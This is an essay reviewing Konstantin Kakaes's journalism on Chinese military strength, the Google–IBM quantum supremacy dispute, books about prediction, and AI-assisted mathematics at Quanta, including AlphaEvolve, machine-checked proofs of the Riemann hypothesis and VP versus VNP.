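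In its December 2025 annual report to Congress, the Pentagon said that China could strike targets 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles away, and that enough such strikes could seriously disrupt the American presence in a regional war. It also expected China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035. Kakaes had granted that China's defence of its borders and surroundings had improved dramatically, and that the balance of power in Asia had shifted. This concession weakens his conclusion about spending, because China can concentrate its forces near Taiwan while the United States spreads its own around the world. Comparing total budgets therefore can't show whether the United States has enough forces where the two are most likely to fight.

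### Google, IBM and quantum supremacy

Three days before the article on China, Kakaes and Lichfield reported on a dispute over a calculation that nobody had run. Ordinary, or classical, computers store information in bits that are either 0 or 1, while quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of both until someone measures them. Physicist John Preskill coined the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the point at which quantum computers can do things that classical ones can't. Thomas Wong of Creighton University pointed out in Nautilus' *Google and IBM Clash Over Milestone Quantum Computing Experiment* that a classical computer can solve the same problems given enough time. Most experts therefore use the term for a calculation that no classical computer can complete in any practical length of time.

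Google's researchers said that Sycamore, their 53-qubit machine, had done such a calculation in 200 seconds, and that Summit, then the most powerful supercomputer, would need 10,000 years. Sycamore applied a random series of operations to its qubits, read off a string of 53 zeros and ones, and repeated this many times. Some strings were more likely than others, and the task was to produce them in roughly the right proportions. Lichfield and Kakaes said this was about as useful as the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds.

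IBM's *On “quantum supremacy”* put Summit's time at 2.5 days. The two estimates differ mainly because of memory. The most direct way to simulate n qubits is to store one number for every possible string and update them all after each operation. At eight bytes a number, that takes

memory = 8 × 2ⁿ bytes

or about 72 petabytes for 53 qubits, where a petabyte is a million gigabytes. Summit had less than 3 petabytes of working memory, so Google assumed a method that needs less memory and far more time. IBM proposed using Summit's hard drives as well, which held 250 petabytes. Every extra qubit doubles the requirement. IBM's estimate for 54 qubits was 5.8 days, as Fortune (2019) reported, and 55 qubits would need 288 petabytes and no longer fit.

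*Quantum supremacy from Google? Not so fast, says IBM* (reprinted in full by StatNano, 2019) has held up well. Lichfield and Kakaes identified IBM's use of hard drives as the main difference between its estimate and Google's, and noted that IBM had not tested its method. Several experts told Quanta Magazine (2019) that IBM was probably right, though even at IBM's estimate of 2.5 days, the Summit supercomputer would have been about a thousand times slower than Google's Sycamore processor.

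Later simulations easily beat IBM's estimate. Sycamore made so many errors that its output was only about 0.2 percent faithful to the ideal result, so a simulation only has to match that. Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang took advantage of this in 2021. They left out some of the connections between qubits, which greatly reduced the computation needed, and still reached about 0.37 percent fidelity in 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. In 2023 Google's own researchers estimated that Frontier, a newer American supercomputer, could simulate the 2019 experiment in about six seconds. In 2024 another Chinese team used 1,432 processors to finish, in under 90 seconds, a version of the task that would have taken Sycamore about ten minutes.

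Lichfield and Kakaes had also written that supremacy was "surely not far off" even if IBM was right, because a slightly larger quantum machine might be too large for a classical computer to simulate. This was a good forecast. The same Google researchers estimated that Frontier would need 47 years to match their 70-qubit experiment, and in December 2024 Google put the figure for its new 105-qubit chip, Willow, at 10²⁵ years. Like the 10,000-year estimate, these figures assume the best simulation methods known at the time. Better methods may lower them too, but the estimates would have to fall very far before classical computers caught up.

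The report's other forecast, that quantum computers able to crack modern codes were probably decades away at least, looks less likely to prove correct. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a standard 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits. By May 2025 Gidney had lowered the estimate to under a million.

### Books about prediction

Kakaes's *5 of the best books about prediction* (2020) consists mostly of quotations from the books. In the introduction, he wrote that important predictions are never only about what will happen, because "right or wrong, they also shape the course of events". The list ran in an issue on prediction. For that issue, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to predict what's coming*, Lichfield had collected forecasts for 2030 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where many of the people are rich or powerful enough to make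 their forecasts come true.

*Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's book about how the Oakland A's baseball team used statistics to find good players, fits the claim best. Oakland did well because other teams underpaid players who were good at reaching base. The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer later found that other teams had stopped underpaying these players by 2004, the year after the book came out.

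Two of the novels on the list fit less well. In Christa Wolf's *Cassandra*, nobody believes the heroine's prophecies, and Troy falls exactly as it would have done without them. In Thomas Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow*, a statistician divides London into 576 squares and predicts how many of them will receive no German rockets, how many one, and so on. He uses the Poisson formula for events that happen independently at random:

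P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where m is the average number of hits per square and P(k) is the share of squares with exactly k hits. Pynchon's grid matches a real study. In 1946 R. D. Clarke, an actuary, published a count of 537 flying bombs that had landed in 576 squares of south London. The average is 0.93, so the formula predicts about 227 squares with no hits and 211 with one. Clarke found 229 and 211. The prediction was excellent and had no effect on where the bombs fell, though it could have changed what Londoners did, since many believed that the Germans were aiming at particular districts.

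Google's figure of 10,000 years is a better example than either novel because it gave programmers a target, which they beat within about two years.

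## Reporting on AI in mathematics at Quanta Magazine

Kakaes joined Quanta Magazine as a senior editor and wrote its 2023 review of mathematics. People still made the famous discoveries that year, including David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, who found a shape whose copies cover an infinite flat surface without the pattern ever repeating. Less than three years later, Kakaes was writing a weekly column about AI-generated proofs.

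### The April 2026 feature

Kakaes began reporting on AI and mathematics in the autumn of 2025, and Quanta published the resulting feature, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, on April 13, 2026. In it, he dates the change to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Olympiad problems have known answers, so this didn't show that AI could do research, but it persuaded mathematicians who had dismissed the models to try them.

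The most informative case in the feature is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, because its users counted their failures. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's large language model, to write programs that search for a good solution, such as an arrangement of points. It scores each program by the solution it produces, then varies the best programs to make the next generation. Terence Tao of UCLA, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two DeepMind mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in the first five months of 2025. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one improvement in a few months, whereas his team needed a day or two, often in fields it did not know well. The method only suits problems whose answers a computer can score, which excludes much of mathematics.

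AlphaEvolve also led mathematicians to a structure they hadn't asked it to find. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues were studying orderings of a deck of cards. Certain swaps of two cards lead upwards from one ordering to another, and the group wanted pairs of orderings with an especially complicated set of orderings between them. With three cards, for example, 231 and 312 lie between 213 and 321, and the four together form a square. Overnight, AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. When the group worked out what those lines did, they found enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the square. Williamson said the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years.

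Kakaes also described First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026. Mathematicians chose ten research questions unlikely to be in any model's training data, and entrants had a week to solve them with AI. The models solved more than half, though some had more human help than others.

### Ernest Ryu and Nesterov's method

The feature's most detailed account of someone working with a chatbot concerns Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, and a method for finding the lowest point of a landscape. The standard technique, gradient descent, takes a step in the steepest downhill direction, over and over:

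xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − s∇f(xₖ)

where xₖ is the position after k steps, f is the height, ∇f is the slope and s sets the size of the step. Engineers train neural networks with variants of this rule. In 1983 the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov added momentum. In its usual modern form, his method first continues in the direction of the last step and only then goes downhill:

yₖ = xₖ + ((k − 1)/(k + 2)) × (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

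xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − s∇f(yₖ)

The fraction approaches 1 as k grows, so each later step repeats almost all of the previous one. The method may overshoot and swing back and forth.

Kakaes's statement that for 42 years nobody could prove that the method converges to the optimal value is not quite accurate. Nesterov proved in 1983 that the height converges to the minimum for convex landscapes, which are shaped like a bowl or a smooth valley. He also showed that after k steps the remaining height shrinks at least as fast as 1/k², compared with 1/k for gradient descent, so a hundredfold improvement takes about ten times as many steps instead of a hundred times as many. The open question was whether the position also settles at a single point. If the valley has a flat floor, it has many lowest points, and the method might get ever closer to the floor while drifting along it forever.

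One evening in October 2025, Ryu gave ChatGPT this problem. It kept producing incorrect proofs, but some of the steps before each error were right and looked useful. He checked every attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back with a new prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, in which the position moves smoothly instead of in steps.

The smooth version has a short proof. Let X be the position at time t, V the velocity, h the height above the valley floor and z any lowest point, and define

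E(z) = t²h + 2|X + tV/2 − z|²

A few lines of calculus show that E(z) never increases, so it must settle at some value. If z and w are two lowest points, subtracting E(w) from E(z) cancels the height term and the square of X + tV/2. The difference depends only on how far X + tV/2 lies along the line between z and w, so that distance settles too, and so does the distance of X along the line. If the position kept returning close to both z and w, the distance of X would have to keep changing, so the position must end up at a single point.

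Ryu needed a few more days to prove the result for Nesterov's actual steps. He judged that a top optimization journal would have published it even without the AI component. His account is good evidence that ChatGPT saved him time, though he had tried the problem before and could recognise a promising fragment in a wrong proof. Kakaes told readers that Ryu took leave from UCLA to work at OpenAI a few months after sharing the paper.

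### Tao, Venkatesh and the end of the feature

Kakaes contrasted Tao's enthusiasm with the caution of Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study. Both hold the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and both expect AI to have a large effect. Tao looked forward to solving thousands of problems at once and studying the results statistically. Venkatesh worried that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding, and said they should try to keep the valuable things in their culture. But Tao also told Kakaes that AI's successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures", and that AI without validation was too unreliable for any serious application.

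The last part of the feature covers the drawbacks. Joel David Hamkins of Notre Dame complained of an "ocean of slop" reaching the journals. Mathematicians hope to filter it by formalizing proofs, which means rewriting them in a language that lets a computer check every step. Formalization used to be slow, specialized work, but AI models can increasingly do it.

The problems AI causes in teaching are harder to fix. Hamkins had stopped setting much homework because AI was writing many of the answers. An unnamed mathematician feared that AI might help today's researchers work faster while preventing the profession from training new ones. Kakaes had made much the same complaint about calculators in 2012, but in the feature he left the argument to the people he interviewed.

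Near the end, he gave his own opinion that mathematics would be diminished if AI pushed it away from its artistic heritage, even if mathematicians proved more theorems each month. He added that no poet talks seriously about running statistics on sonnets to find the best ones. This is a neat reply to Tao's plan for statistical studies, but the comparison is limited because other mathematicians can build on a theorem whether or not anyone enjoyed proving it, and a sonnet has no such use.

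Some of the feature dated quickly. Kakaes wrote in April that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. On May 20, 37 days after publication, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

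Tao had compared AI systems to jumping robots that could clear a six-foot wall but were nowhere near the Everests of mathematics. By the end of November, AI had helped settle the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which are among the hardest in mathematics. Kakaes had been more careful when writing in his own voice, saying that even the most astute observers could not be sure how the models would develop.

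### A change of mind

In *Transformation*, the weekly dispatch that Quanta launched in September 2026, Kakaes began by admitting a mistake. When he started reporting the feature, he had expected AI to have only a few niche uses in mathematics, like any other tool. He knew that language models made things up, he had found them unreliable in his own limited use, and after two and a half decades in journalism he was used to hype from the technology industry. As he talked to mathematicians over the following months, he concluded that fundamental change had not yet arrived but was coming.

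Kakaes blamed his poor intuition about exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling, so ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Computing power has grown this way for most of a century, and he wrote that the leading AI models had "likewise grown exponentially". This is easy to check for the computation used to train a model, because anyone can count arithmetic operations, but mathematical skill has no such unit. He raised the same objection in 2012 to counting patents as a measure of innovation. Ryu's proof and the AlphaEvolve results are better reasons for changing his mind than exponential growth.

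The dispatch aims to explain new results promptly and say how much they matter, including whether AI has solved a hard problem or shown that a problem was easier than people thought. It also aims to follow how mathematicians respond, from those who welcome AI to those who want to keep it out of the subject altogether. Venkatesh had written that mathematicians would have to renegotiate what mathematics is, and Kakaes called the dispatch a chronicle of that renegotiation.

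An early entry shows how he pursued the first aim. In August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. A complex structure is a set of overlapping maps that label the points of a space with complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The ordinary sphere needs only two maps. A lamp at the north pole would cast the shadow of every other point onto a flat plane, at a position labeled z. A lamp at the south pole would give a second map, with positions labeled w. After one of the maps is flipped over, w = 1/z wherever they overlap, so complex arithmetic alone converts positions on one map to positions on the other.

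Each point on a six-dimensional sphere needs three complex numbers, and the maps have to fit together in the same way. The German mathematician Heinz Hopf raised the general question in 1947 and ruled out spheres of four and eight dimensions. By 1951 others had ruled out ten and above, leaving only six dimensions unresolved.

Alpöge's paper ran to nearly 100 pages, and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed. Kakaes asked several experts whether they believed the result, and one of them, Phillip Engel, had done enough of the calculations to convince himself. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had formalized a version of the statement. Abouzaid said this made mathematicians confident that it was true, though they had only begun to digest the argument. Kakaes reported that one reason people had missed the structure for so long was that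 an influential 1996 paper had asserted it could not exist. Mathematicians now think that paper is wrong.

### The Mathathon

The October 22 entry in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a "Mathathon" planned by Caiman Moreno-Earle and Brian Zhao, students at the California Institute of Technology, in which 100 teams would spend 40 hours using AI on open problems. The students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of perhaps $50,000, and Anthropic agreed to the full amount. OpenAI then pledged the same amount.

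Tasmin Chu, a graduate student there, drafted an open letter calling on the organisers to suspend the event. The signatories feared that AI companies would take the credit for students' work and that the contest would flood mathematics with poor papers. Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the organisers talking to some of the critics. One critic, Mayla Ward, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of old results. Zhao began collecting proofs that are long and hard to follow, including one of more than 250 pages that fills a 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.

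Under the new plan, teams would still work for 40 hours, but some would then spend two months revising their results with mentors. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as the talks began, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways soon afterwards. A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over, and the organisers set the event for mid-November.

According to the headline, early adopters and critics had found common ground. Kakaes's evidence is a joint statement and participants' accounts of the talks. Tao, who said there had been less disagreement than reports suggested, was both the mediator and the head of a new sponsor. The AI companies had also left, which removed one of the critics' main objections, so it is hard to tell how much either side changed its mind. Zhao still spoke of a big divide, with 2,000 mathematicians signing the letter and 2,000 people applying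 to take part or judge.

### Proofs that nobody has read

In November Kakaes wrote about the problem of understanding what AI had proved. OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. One concerned Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a law about prime numbers. In *No. 033* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) summarised Kakaes's November 5 dispatch on the race to simplify that proof. Ben Green of Oxford produced new versions by talking to AI models, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Mathematicians could no longer be first to prove the result, so they were competing for the shortest and most elementary proof.

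The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on November 20, is at the other extreme. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function that begins

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For instance, it guarantees that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is wrong by no more than 1.1 million. Alpöge proved a more general form that also rules out Landau-Siegel zeros.

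He worked with Claude for months and published the result as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, reading one would take 34 years.

*No. 035* (Torres, 2026) summarises the two dispatches Kakaes published that day. He described the checks in order. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon. Independent versions of Lean then compiled it again, in case Lean itself had a bug. Finally, a program called a comparator looked for altered definitions. This check matters because a computer will accept any valid proof of the statement in the file, and quietly redefining the zeta function could make that statement trivial. The comparator was still running when Kakaes wrote. The next day the Lean community reported that the code had passed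 and that the theorem matched the standard formal statement of the hypothesis.

Torres also reported Kakaes's prediction that, if the code passed, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The prediction was correct. On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked Alpöge's proof last of three by how well people had "digested" them. That is close to the worry Venkatesh had raised in April. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reported that three mathematicians have since started a project to extract a proof that people can read.

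Formalization doesn't always help with understanding, even when there is a written proof. Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written argument. So the computer check establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is right.

On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic calculation, are different. Quanta covered the pair on December 3. The question comes down to two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, and for 20 rows there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026)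 explains, Anthropic proved that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, and that any algebraic calculation of it needs at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps for a grid with n rows, where c is a constant. A polynomial such as n⁵ is the same as 2^(5 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Kakaes had promised to ask whether AI was solving hard problems or finding that some were easier than they looked. Two proofs on one day, after more than forty years without any, suggest that this problem had become solvable by current models, though that doesn't mean it is easy for people.

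Mathematicians also disagree about whose name belongs on such papers, a question Kakaes raised when he launched the dispatch. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic names Claude as an author. The number of papers also keeps growing. Torres cited a report that mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 75 percent higher in September than a year before, and that the server now accepts only two papers per person each month.

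Kakaes seems to have taken no public position on AI safety, alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) or regulation. His April feature and his September and October dispatches cover AI's effects on mathematics and the people who do it, but not those subjects. Other journalists have connected AI's work in mathematics to AI safety. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asked whether the Riemann proof was a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".
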